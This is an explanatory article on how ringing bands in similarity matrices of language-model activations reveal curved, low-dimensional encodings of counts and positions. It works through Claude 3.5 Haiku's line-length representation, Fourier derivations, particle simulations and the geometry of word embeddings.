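# Ringing bands in similarity matrices as evidence of curved encodings of counts and positions

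## What is a similarity matrix, and what does a ringing band in it look like?

A language model encodes a quantity, such as a position in a text, as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. To see how a model arranges the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, researchers can compare their vectors in pairs and enter the results in a square table called a similarity matrix. For some quantities, the table shows a bright diagonal with alternating negative and positive bands on either side. This pattern is called ringing, a term from signal processing for an oscillation that dies away after a sharp peak. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found such bands in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they attributed to packing a one-dimensional curve into about six dimensions.

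### The line-breaking task

The quantity in that study is the number of characters on a line. Source code, e-mail archives and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width, and a model trained on such documents has to predict the breaks along with the words. A person could look at the right margin, but a language model receives the text only as a list of integers, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). These integers don't indicate how many characters each token contains.

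Two prompts with a limit of 50 characters per line show why predicting line breaks is difficult. In one, the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct prediction is a line break. In the other prompt, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which would bring the line to only 46 characters, so it fits. To get both cases right, a model needs the line width, the length of the next word, and the character count, meaning the number of characters since the last line break, including those of the current token.

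Gurnee and colleagues stripped the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five, always at a word boundary. At every width, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line. The model must therefore represent the character count internally.

### One vector for each count

A model processes text in layers, and for each token it maintains a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Such a vector holds far more than a character count. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*,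 writes it as a sum,

x = φ(z) + η(ξ),

where z is the value of interest, φ(z) is the part of the vector that depends on it, and η(ξ) is everything else. If z runs along an interval and φ is continuous and gives every value its own point, φ(z) traces a curve. If z runs round a circle, it traces a loop.

The simplest way to isolate φ(z) is to average the model's internal vectors over all tokens with the same value of z. For a count of 40, the resulting mean activation vector is φ(40) plus the average of everything else in the vectors. That second term is the same for all counts if the other content is independent of the count.

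Another way is to train a probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts the count from the internal vector. A classifier with 150 possible answers learns 150 weight vectors, one per count. Researchers can also look for the count among sparse features, which they find by training a small two-layer network to rebuild each internal vector from a few directions in a large set. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reviews this family of methods. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten of these directions respond to ranges of the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65.

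Comparing two vectors takes a little arithmetic. The dot product multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors,

cos(i, j) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|),

so that only direction counts: 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. Analysts often subtract the average of all the vectors first, a step called centring, because a large component common to every vector would otherwise push all the cosines towards 1. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in order of importance. For the 150 mean activation vectors from layer 2 of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the top six directions hold 95% of the variation.

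### Building and reading the matrix

In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) compute a similarity matrix for token positions in a sequence. They take the internal vectors at one layer of a model such as GPT-2, average them at each position over thousands of text sequences, subtract the overall mean, scale each result to length one, and compute the dot product of every pair. For 128 positions, this gives a 128-by-128 matrix in which each entry is the cosine between two centred means.

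With counts from 1 to 150, the table has 22,500 entries. The entry in row 40 and column 47 is the similarity between the vectors for 40 and 47, and equals the entry in row 47 and column 40. Each entry on the diagonal from top left to bottom right compares a vector with itself, so it is 1. That leaves 11,175 distinct pairs of different counts.

The pairs 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and so on lie one step off the diagonal, at lag 1. Each further line parallel to the diagonal has its own lag, up to 149 in the corner. Averaging along these lines gives the similarity profile, a curve of similarity against lag. If similarity depends only on lag, the profile contains all the information in the matrix, but real matrices only approximate this. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the probes respond to wider ranges as the count grows, so the bands spread apart towards the lower right and averaging over a whole line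 smears them. It therefore helps to plot a few single rows as well. The far end of the profile also calls for some caution, because 149 pairs contribute to lag 1 and only one contributes to lag 149.

The bands also depend on the order of the rows. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, make this point about the equivalent tool in neuroscience, a table of distances between patterns of brain activity. Shuffling the rows and columns together leaves the numbers the same but removes the visible pattern. Counts have a natural order, so an analyst can't choose one that makes the bands look clearer. Kriegeskorte and Kievit treat looking at such a table as exploration, and ask for prior hypotheses and statistical tests before drawing theoretical conclusions from it.

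Three patterns matter most for counts and positions:

- **A single diagonal band.** A bright stripe fades into an even background. The profile falls and then stays flat: neighbouring values resemble each other, and all distant pairs are equally unrelated.
- **Damped alternating bands.** A dark stripe flanks the bright one on each side, then comes a fainter bright stripe, perhaps followed by a still fainter dark one. The profile dips below its far-away level, rises above it and settles in shrinking swings. This is ringing, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku the mean activation vectors, the probes and the sparse-feature directions all show it.
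- **Evenly repeated bands.** The stripes are as strong near the corners as near the diagonal, and the profile is a steady wave that keeps returning to the same height.

When a similarity matrix has ringing, two counts at a moderate lag can be less similar than two counts much further apart, so higher similarity does not always mean closer values. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose that cosine similarity reflects the distance between values, but they state the hypothesis only for values near each other, so ringing at longer lags does not contradict it.

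### Eight points on a circle

A small case shows every step. Place eight values at equal steps of 45 degrees round a circle of radius one. To two decimals their vectors are (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71), (0, 1), (−0.71, 0.71), (−1, 0), (−0.71, −0.71), (0, −1) and (0.71, −0.71). They average to zero, so centring changes nothing, and they all have length one, so cosine and dot product agree. For values 2 and 3 the dot product is 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 1 = 0.71. For values 2 and 4 it is 0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0. The full matrix is:

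| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| **2** | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |
| **4** | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| **5** | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| **6** | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
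| **7** | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| **8** | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

Each line parallel to the diagonal has the same number throughout, so the first row gives the whole profile, which is a cosine wave: 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71. The rise at the end is not ringing. It occurs because values 1 and 8 have a lag of 7 but are next to each other on the circle, and their high similarity appears in the off-diagonal corners of the table. If values 9 to 16 went round the same circle again, the wave would repeat at full strength and the matrix would show evenly repeated bands. Values 1 and 9 would then have the same vector and be indistinguishable.

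We can now give each of the eight points two more coordinates, which go round a second circle at twice the speed. The loop no longer lies in a plane but curves through four dimensions. The similarity at each lag becomes the average of two cosine waves, and the profile from one point to the point opposite is 1, 0.35, −0.5, −0.35, 0. The central peak is narrower than before. Similarity is now lowest at lag 2 and rises back to zero by lag 4, so opposite points are no longer the least similar.

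### What the matrix determines

The dot products between vectors determine the whole set up to rotation and reflection. Let X be the table whose columns are the vectors, so that the matrix of all dot products is G = XᵀX. Rotating or reflecting the whole set means multiplying X by a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, which leaves the dot products unchanged because (QX)ᵀ(QX) = XᵀQᵀQX = XᵀX. Conversely, a standard factorisation, the eigendecomposition G = UΛUᵀ, yields a set of points, the columns of Λ^(1/2)Uᵀ, with exactly the dot products in G. Any other set with those dot products is a rotated or reflected copy of it.

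Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015), in *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, illustrate the reconstruction with a railway timetable. They treated the travel times between five Swiss cities, such as 33 minutes from Lausanne to Geneva and 158 from Geneva to Zürich, as distances, then chose an origin and converted the distances to dot products. Factorising these gave five points on a plane. After rotation and scaling, the points lay close to the cities' places on the map, even though trains differ in speed and tracks bend round lakes and mountains.

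Cosines determine the arrangement in the same way once every vector is scaled to length one, but they contain no information about the original lengths. For example, eight points at distances 1 through 8 from the origin along a single ray all have cosine 1 with one another, just as eight copies of one point would.

The lost orientation has no meaning on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream, along with all the weights that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The count curve's orientation relative to the weights of later layers is meaningful, but a similarity matrix computed only from count vectors does not contain it.

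An accurate similarity matrix therefore describes the geometry of the vectors in another form. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that the full set of PCA coordinates exactly reproduces the table of dot products between centred vectors. The paper prints the matrix and the geometry side by side for months of the year, which form a closed loop, and for historical years, which form an open curve. It traces both shapes to text in which how often two words occur together depends only on the time between them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, with the circle of months as the simplest case.

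A plot of only the first two or three principal components can leave out bends in other dimensions, while a similarity matrix that uses all the dimensions includes them. For example, days of the week and months in the model Mistral 7B look like circles in two dimensions, but Modell and colleagues found that both weave up and down through a third.

### What the matrix leaves open

Even a matrix with crisp bands leaves three questions unanswered.

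The bands may partly reflect how the activations were processed. To turn residual stream activations into a similarity matrix, an analyst averages them, may centre them, rescales them, and sometimes keeps only a few components or trains a probe. Any of these steps can change the similarity profile. Averaging and probing also produce different sets of vectors. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, six components account for 95% of the variation among the mean activation vectors but 82% of the variation among the probe vectors.

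The quantity an analyst chooses for the labels may not be the one the model encodes, because quantities in text are often correlated. A line with more characters usually has more tokens, for example. In texts wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, a count of 140 can occur only where the wrap width is at least 140, so the mean vector for 140 also contains whatever the model encodes about wide lines. Averaging works when other features vary independently of the count, and line width does not. Gurnee and colleagues report that their first attempts made little progress because they trained probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width.

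A linear regression can predict a count accurately even when the encoding is curved. A regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, although the counts do not lie along a straight line. Regression works as long as the curve advances steadily in one direction, even if it bends in others.

A similarity matrix shows only correlation, so it can't establish that the model uses the curve. Probes have the same limitation, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that they can succeed on internal vectors that have no causal connection to the output. Testing for use requires changing the vectors and seeing how the output changes. Modell did this in Llama 2-7b by adding vectors that trace the curve for time, which shifted the release year the model gave for a song, film or book towards a chosen target.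 In the "aluminum" prompt, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the mean vector for the true count with the mean vectors for other counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

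## Why does a curve packed into few dimensions produce ringing?

When a smooth, evenly spaced curve lies in a few dimensions, its similarity profile is a sum of a few slow waves. Such a sum can't drop from a tall peak to zero and stay there. It swings below and above zero, and those swings are the off-diagonal bands. Gurnee and colleagues derive the effect for an idealised ring of 150 values, where every step has an exact formula.

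### A target that needs 150 dimensions

Suppose the values 1 to 150 are arranged in a circle, so that 150 is next to 1. The lag between two values is now the number of steps between them the shorter way round, at most 75. Suppose also that we want each value to have a unit vector similar to those of its near neighbours and orthogonal to all the others.

With 150 dimensions, each value can easily have a vector that overlaps only with those of nearby values. For example, value 1 can have the entry 1/√10 in coordinates 1 to 10 and zeros elsewhere, value 2 the same entry in coordinates 2 to 11, and so on, wrapping round after coordinate 150. Each vector has length 1, because the squares of its ten non-zero entries are each 1/10. Up to lag 10, two vectors at lag d share 10 − d non-zero coordinates, so their dot product is 1 − d/10. Beyond lag 10, it is zero. The similarity matrix therefore has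 one bright band on an even background, with no ringing. Each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front, which makes the matrix circulant.

### Waves as eigenvectors

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that keeps its shape when the matrix multiplies it and changes only in scale. The scale factor is the eigenvalue. All circulant matrices of the same size share one set of eigenvectors, the waves that fit a whole number of times round the circle. To see why, take the wave w(j) = cos(2πmj/150), which completes m cycles, and let f(d) be the similarity at shift d. Entry i of the product is

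Σ f(d) w(i − d) = λₘ w(i), where λₘ = Σ f(d) cos(2πmd/150),

and both sums run over all 150 shifts. The identity cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b splits each term in two. The sine parts cancel, because f has the same value d steps forward and d steps back, and the cosine parts leave the original wave times a constant. The sine wave with m cycles works equally well and has the same eigenvalue. The full set of 150 consists of a constant list, 74 pairs of cosine and sine waves, and one wave that flips its sign at every step.

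An eigenvalue measures how much its wave contributes to the matrix. In the ten-coordinate example, it is 10 for the constant, 9.86 for each wave with one cycle, 9.43 for each with two and 8.76 for each with three, and it reaches zero at fifteen cycles. No small group of waves accounts for most of the eigenvalues' total of 150, because a narrow peak requires many waves in nearly equal amounts.

Karkada and colleagues prove a matching result for word vectors. For words on a closed loop, such as the months, each principal component is a sine or cosine wave. The strength of each pair of waves is a Fourier coefficient of the co-occurrence function, which gives how often two words occur together at a given distance. These coefficients are calculated in the same way as λₘ.

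### Keeping five waves

With only k dimensions available, the best approximation to the target keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and discards the rest. For k = 5 these are the constant and the waves with one and two cycles. Write θ = 2πd/150 for the angle that belongs to lag d. Each pair of waves contributes one cosine term, and the dot products become

(10 + 2 × 9.86 cos θ + 2 × 9.43 cos 2θ) / 150.

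At lag 0 this is only 0.32, because the other 145 dimensions held about two-thirds of each vector's squared length. Every vector has shrunk by the same factor, so dividing by 0.32 gives the cosines. The three terms then have weights of 0.21, 0.41 and 0.39. These are so close to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 that we can treat the five dimensions as equally strong:

s(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

At lag 10, where the target has reached zero, s is still 0.83. It reaches 0 at lag 30, falls to −0.25 near lag 43, returns to 0 at lag 60 and rises to +0.20 at lag 75, on the opposite side of the circle. The bright diagonal is therefore three times as wide as the target's. A dark band runs beside it from lag 30 to lag 60, followed by a fainter bright band.

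The vectors behind this profile are

v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5,

where θ is now a value's own angle on the circle. The first coordinate is the same for every value, and the other four trace the same kind of rippled loop as in the earlier eight-point example.

The profile s can't stay at zero because it is made of too few waves. A sum of a constant and waves of up to two cycles is zero at no more than four points around the circle, unless it is zero everywhere. The profile reaches that limit, crossing zero at lags 30 and 60 on either side. The target is zero at 131 of the 150 shifts, so no such sum can match it.

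Engineers call the same behaviour in signals the Gibbs phenomenon. If they rebuild a sudden jump from only the signal's slowest waves, the result overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height and then wobbles. Adding more waves squeezes the wobble closer to the jump but does not shrink the overshoot. In both cases, a sharp cut-off causes the ringing by keeping the slower waves at full strength and removing all the faster ones.

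### How the bands depend on the number of dimensions

For any odd number k of equally strong dimensions, the profile is the Dirichlet kernel, scaled so that its peak is 1:

s(θ) = sin(kθ/2) / (k sin(θ/2)).

With n values on the circle, the top of this fraction is zero at lags n/k, 2n/k, 3n/k and so on. For n = 150 the first swings are:

| Equally strong dimensions | First zero | First dip | First rebound |
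|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | lag 50 | −0.33 at lag 75 | none |
| 5 | lag 30 | −0.25 near lag 43 | +0.20 at lag 75 |
| 7 | lag 21 | −0.23 near lag 31 | +0.16 near lag 53 |
| 15 | lag 10 | −0.22 near lag 14 | +0.13 near lag 25 |

Adding dimensions moves the bands closer to the diagonal but hardly weakens the dip. When the number of dimensions k is large and the lag d is small compared with the whole circle, the profile approaches sin(x)/x, with x = πkd/n. Its first trough is about −0.22 and its next peak about +0.13, regardless of k.

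The zeros are about n/k apart for n values in k dimensions, so each band is about n/k wide and successive dark bands are about 2n/k apart. Conversely, a profile of 150 values that first crosses zero at lag 30 suggests about five dimensions. This spacing holds only if the dimensions have roughly equal strength, since a spectrum that fades gradually can give much weaker bands or none.

Claude 3.5 Haiku offers a partial comparison. Gurnee and colleagues trained character-count probes after each of layers 0 to 3 and plotted single rows of their similarity matrices, at counts of 30, 60, 90 and 120. From layer to layer, the central peak narrowed and the secondary bands rose. Extra dimensions could explain the narrowing by themselves. But adding dimensions beyond five equally strong ones shrinks the rebound, so the higher bands suggest that the faster waves were also gaining strength relative to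 the slow ones.

### A line of text has two ends

Character counts lie on an interval rather than a circle, so 150 is not next to 1. Entries shifted off the end of a row in the target matrix therefore don't return at the front, so the matrix is no longer circulant and its eigenvectors are no longer exact whole-cycle waves.

Karkada and colleagues needed a separate proof for an interval. They assume that co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance, as they found it does for historical years. The components are still sines and cosines, but they alternate, and each has its own frequency. Each new dimension adds a component with roughly half a cycle more than the last. On a circle, a sine and a cosine share each frequency, so each new frequency takes up two dimensions. These differences nearly cancel away from the ends, and if the components are equally strong, similarity still first crosses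 zero near lag n/k, or around lag 25 for 150 counts in six dimensions.

The rule fails near the ends, where the vectors differ in length from those in the middle and similarity depends on a pair's position as well as its lag. Claude 3.5 Haiku also departs from the ideal because its peaks widen as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues fitted Fourier waves to the count curve and found that they explained at most 10% less of the variation than the same number of principal components. The waves therefore describe Haiku's curve well but not exactly, and the paper attributes the gap to the widening peaks.

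### Why a model might bend the curve

Placing the counts along a straight line would keep neighbours close together, but it would make them hard for a transformer to distinguish. To tell 41 from 42 despite noise, the model would need some minimum distance δ between neighbours. If the first vector had length δ, the 150th would have length 150δ. But a transformer's layers rescale the vectors they read to a standard size, which leaves mostly their direction. A straight line seen from the origin spans at most 180 degrees, so even if the 150 counts were evenly spread over that range, neighbours would be only 1.2 degrees apart.

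Neighbouring counts are 2.4 degrees apart on a plain circle, 4.8 degrees apart on a rippled curve with seven equally strong dimensions, and about 10 degrees apart on one with fifteen. The curve stays on a sphere of fixed size but becomes longer as it bends through more dimensions, so neighbouring counts move apart without any vector growing. The curve also bends back towards parts of itself, which produces the bright secondary bands.

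At the other extreme, a model could give each of the 150 counts its own dimension. Even neighbouring counts would then be at right angles, but counting characters would take up 150 dimensions that other information could use. Gurnee and colleagues add that this encoding would not be robust to errors in the model's own estimate, because mistaking 41 for 42 would change the vector as much as mistaking 41 for 140. Small errors do occur. Probes trained after layer 1 have a root mean squared error of about five characters. A broad peak makes such errors less harmful, because nearby counts have similar vectors.

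Two quantities are also hard to compare when each is encoded along a straight line. If a count and a line width are each a single number, the dot product multiplies them, and the product keeps growing with no natural threshold where they match. With curves in more dimensions, a linear map can rotate one curve to align with the other so that the dot product peaks at a chosen difference.

If this capacity argument is right, a shorter range of values should need fewer dimensions. The number of characters remaining on the line fits this prediction, since Gurnee and colleagues found that two principal components account for 92% of the variation for values below 40. The support is modest because this is one comparison within one model, and the two quantities differ in more than their range.

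Chris Olah wrote in a July 2024 note for the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, that a set of vectors may occupy more dimensions than its basic shape requires because the model needs particular distances between the points. An analyst who sees a clean loop in the first few principal components might dismiss the remaining components as noise, although the right distances depend on them.

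### Particles on a sphere

Gurnee and colleagues also built a physical model that has no target matrix and discards no waves. They placed 100 points on a sphere of radius one in six-dimensional space and gave them a circular order so that the sequence had no ends. Each point attracts the six points on either side of it in that order and repels the other 87. They chose this width to match the typical error of the probes. Friction slows the movement, and the program puts the points back on the sphere after every small time step.

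The points arrange themselves into a rippled closed curve, and the matrix of their dot products shows two rings. Repulsion explains why some points that are far apart along the curve are close together on the sphere. Each point repels 87 others and, acting alone, would push them all to the far side of the sphere. But those 87 also repel one another, so they spread out, and some end up on the near side, where their dot product with the first point is positive.

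A narrower zone of attraction or a higher dimension makes the curve bend more and strengthens the ringing. As the number of points grows and the zone narrows, the curve approaches one that fills the whole space. In three dimensions, the curve looks like the seam of a baseball, a shape that Modell and colleagues also found in principal-component plots of colours, dates and years. The simulation sometimes gets stuck in a poor arrangement, especially in three dimensions, where a curve on the surface of a sphere tends to cross itself. Widening the zone of attraction and then narrowing it again usually frees the points.

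The published force law doesn't quite match this description. For two points at lag d and distance r, it sets the attraction inside the zone to (1 − (d − 1)/2)/r, which is zero at lag 3 and becomes a repulsion at lags 4 to 6. If the program uses the formula as printed, only the two nearest neighbours on each side attract. The simulation therefore supports the general claim, that attraction between neighbours and repulsion between distant points can produce ringing in a low-dimensional space, better than it supports any exact relation between the width of the zone and the bands.

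### Ringing as interference between features

The bands can also be interpreted in terms of sparse features. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it lets their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others with overlapping directions appear slightly active or suppressed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of informal research notes, measures the interference between two features by the dot product of their directions.

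The count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku overlap because they share too few dimensions for each to have a direction at right angles to all the others. Gurnee and colleagues attribute both the wide diagonal stripe and the bands beside it to this overlap, so the interference account and the geometric one describe the same dot products.

The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix determine the minimum overlap among n unit vectors in k dimensions. At most k of them are non-zero, and they add up to n. The squares of the matrix's entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the k eigenvalues are equal. This minimum is k(n/k)² = n²/k, so the average squared cosine over the whole matrix is at least 1/k. For 150 vectors in five dimensions, the minimum is 0.2, and the profile s(θ) reaches it exactly. For ten directions in six dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between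 different directions is at least 0.27.

The calculation limits only the total overlap. Because the counts are ordered, overlap does least harm between neighbours (confusing 40 with 42 seldom matters), and much of it falls there. The rest appears in the outer bands. Gurnee and colleagues think the model tolerates these bands because attention passes its scores through a softmax, which favours the largest score and suppresses the smaller ones.

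If the overlap is a property of the model, it shouldn't depend on how many features the analyst looks for. When Gurnee and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes, the count features responded to very similar ranges, and their directions showed ringing each time. It is less clear how other dictionaries would divide up a rippled curve. Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath trained sparse autoencoders, the small networks that find such features, on artificial shapes in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). When the points varied in distance from the origin as well as in direction, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra features after about two per dimension. The paper leaves open how ripples through many other dimensions would affect this result.

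### An early prediction

Gurnee and colleagues credit the prediction of ripples to a toy model that Olah and Josh Batson described in the May 2023 updates. Olah and Batson wanted to know how a network would store a continuous quantity, such as the orientation of a curve in an image. They arranged many features around a circle and trained a small network to compress and reconstruct their activity. For each example, they drew a random angle θ and a strength m. The feature at angle φ had activity m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ|/ℓ was at most π/2, and zero otherwise.

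The length scale ℓ sets how finely the network has to resolve the angle. When ℓ is small, each example activates only a narrow group of neighbouring features, much like the narrow peak in the 150-value target. Olah and Batson varied ℓ to see how the network arranged the features, and found that a continuous circle could break up into discrete units. They called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that training had failed at the smallest length scale. Gorton later observed similar ripples among curve-detecting features in Inception v1, an image-recognition network.

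### What "optimal" means

Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations optimal. In the Fourier derivation, "optimal" means that no other set of vectors in k dimensions reproduces the target matrix with a smaller sum of squared errors. The best fit can still be poor. In the ten-coordinate example, the five strongest waves account for only 47% of the sum of the target's squared entries.

The guarantee applies to dot products before any rescaling. If the five-dimensional vectors must have length one, the best fit adds about 20.3 to each of the five eigenvalues. They become 30.3, 30.1, 30.1, 29.7 and 29.7, which are even closer to equal. The formula for five equally strong dimensions is therefore almost exactly the best solution with unit vectors, and the ringing does not come from the rescaling.

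None of this shows that training solves the same problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to predict text, without a given target matrix or a limit of six dimensions for character counts. The target is an assumption about which counts the model needs to distinguish, and a different target can favour different waves. Squared error is also only one way to score a fit. The particle model is optimal in a different sense, with respect to its own forces. Unlike the Fourier curve, the curves it finds generally have no linear map that slides them along themselves.

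Other studies nevertheless cite the derivation as an explanation. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) examines attention heads that detect when a text is about to reach a target length. It compares the heads' queries, which vary with the current position, with their keys, which vary with the target length. The cosine similarity falls away from the diagonal and then rises slightly, and the paper refers to the argument about projecting a curve into fewer dimensions. The slight rise is consistent with that argument but does not show how many waves the heads use or how sharply the waves' strengths drop.

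Ripples can also arise without a shortage of dimensions. Karkada and colleagues prove their results for word vectors with as many dimensions as the language statistics require, and there the ripples are the faster waves of the co-occurrence function. If that function decays exponentially, the dot products before centring decay in the same way and never rebound, even though the curve ripples through many dimensions. Ringing requires a sharper drop in the strength of the waves. The published total for Haiku, 95% of the variation in six components, is compatible with either a sharp drop after the sixth or a steady fade.

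## Which kinds of encoding give which band patterns?

The band pattern depends on the spectrum, which is how much of the variation is in slow waves and how much in fast ones. When similarity depends only on lag, an analyst can calculate the band pattern from the spectrum or the spectrum from the band pattern.

### From spectrum to profile and back

Take n values on a circle, with vectors of length one whose similarities depend only on lag. Their similarity profile is

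s(d) = Σ wₘ cos(2πmd/n),

where m is the number of cycles a wave completes round the circle. The weight wₘ is the share of each vector's squared length that lies in the dimensions of wave m. Squared lengths can't be negative, so the weights can't be either, and they add up to 1. Each weight follows from the eigenvalue λₘ, which the profile determines: it is 2λₘ/n for a pair of waves, and λₘ/n for the constant (m = 0) and for the wave that flips its sign at every step. Bochner's theorem, a standard mathematical result, extends this to an endless line, where a wave can have any frequency.

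Every wave peaks at lag 0 and no weight is negative, so similarity can't be higher at any other lag. If it returns to 1 at some lag, every wave with nonzero weight has completed a whole number of cycles, and two values separated by that lag have the same vector. A rebound that stays below 1 requires at least two waves of different frequencies that have moved out of phase.

For 150 values on a circle, five encodings compare as follows:

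| Encoding | Weights | Similarity profile |
|---|---|---|
| One circle, one turn | All on one wave | Falls to −1 at lag 75 |
| Five equally strong dimensions | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | −0.25 near lag 43, +0.20 at lag 75 |
| Five dimensions of fading strength | 0.31, 0.45, 0.24 | −0.03 near lag 49, +0.11 at lag 75 |
| Exponential decay, all dimensions | Fading through all the waves | Falls to 0.01 at lag 75, never below zero |
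| Waves with periods 10, 5 and 2 | One third each | Returns to 1 at every multiple of 10 |

### A straight line and a circle

The table omits the straight-line encoding because its similarities depend on more than lag. If the vector for count i is i times some fixed vector, all the cosines are 1 before centring. After centring, the vectors for 1 to 75 point one way and those for 76 to 150 the other. The matrix then consists of four solid blocks, with +1 within each half and −1 between the halves. Counts 74 and 77 have a cosine of −1 at lag 3, while 1 and 75 have a cosine of +1 at lag 74. Averaging by lag hides these blocks, because the profile falls smoothly through zero at lag 50 to −1 at lag 75 and stays there.

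A circle gives a single undamped wave. If the values cover only part of the circle, the matrix shows only part of the wave. For example, similarity falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a quarter turn, and no second band appears.

### A sharp edge or a gradual fade

The two five-dimensional encodings in the table use the same waves: the constant and the waves with one and two cycles. Only the strengths differ. The first is the earlier example of a flat spectrum with a sharp edge. In the second, the strength of each dimension is 1/(1 + (0.2πm)²), which gives 1, 0.72 and 0.39 for m = 0, 1 and 2. Each wave above the constant has two dimensions, so the profile is

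s(θ) = (1 + 1.43 cos θ + 0.78 cos 2θ) / 3.21.

The similarity first crosses zero near lag 42 instead of lag 30, and the trough shrinks from −0.25 to about −0.03. In a heatmap, the dark band would be hard to see.

The small remaining swing comes from leaving out every wave after the second. If we restore these faster waves at their own decreasing strengths, similarity falls from 1 to 0.01 without going below zero or rising again. Other gradual spectra behave the same way. For example, weights that fall off along a bell curve give a bell-shaped profile.

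### How word statistics produce a fading spectrum

These fading strengths belong to an exponential decay, which Karkada and colleagues found in text. They start from how often two words occur near each other. If Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the words' separate frequencies and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency of the pair, the normalised co-occurrence is

M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

An entry of M is positive when its two words occur together more often than chance would predict, and always lies between −2 and 2. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate M.

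The central assumption, translation symmetry, is that M depends only on the distance between two words on some underlying scale. For instance, January and February should co-occur about as strongly as November and December. The kernel C gives M as a function of this distance.

For a closed sequence such as the months, let x run from −1 to 1 round the year. The kernel is

C(Δ) = Σ exp(−|Δ + 2r|/σ),

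summed over all whole numbers of turns r, because a "January" near an "April" may be the January before it or the one after. The length σ sets how fast co-occurrence decays. With enough dimensions and a large number of words, the vectors have the coordinates

aₘ cos(kₘx) and aₘ sin(kₘx), with kₘ = πm and aₘ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²kₘ²)),

apart from a common factor. For σ = 0.2, the squares of these amplitudes are in the same proportions as the fading strengths above.

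An open sequence such as historical years has the kernel exp(−|Δ|/σ). The amplitude formula stays the same, but sines and cosines alternate, each shifted to average zero and rescaled. Their frequencies solve

kₘ = (m + 1)π/2 − arctan(σkₘ) for odd m,

kₘ = mπ/2 + arctan(kₘ/(1 + σ(1 + σ)kₘ²)) for even m.

Since kₘ appears on both sides, it has to be found numerically. For σ = 0.2, the first four components complete 0.84, 1.22, 1.74 and 2.16 cycles over the whole range.

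Karkada and colleagues tested the formulas on word embeddings from English Wikipedia (2.72 billion tokens, a 25,000-word vocabulary) and on the internal vectors of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They estimated σ from the co-occurrence counts, then predicted both the curves and the matrices of dot products. The predictions matched well for the months and the years from 1700 to 2020. Plotting one component of the year embeddings against another gave the looping figures that two sine waves of different frequencies trace.

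The exceptions have identifiable causes. "May" is out of place among the word embeddings because it is also a verb, but in Gemma it returns to its place when the prompt mentions months. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss. Gemma's matrix for years has extra bright lines parallel to the diagonal because Gemma reads each digit as a separate token, which gives 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar vectors.

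The theory also simplifies the statistics by assuming that M has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia about half of them are negative. The learned vectors then reproduce a version of M with the signs of those negative eigenvalues reversed. Karkada and colleagues say this is why they predict the frequencies and relative strengths of the waves but usually not their absolute size.

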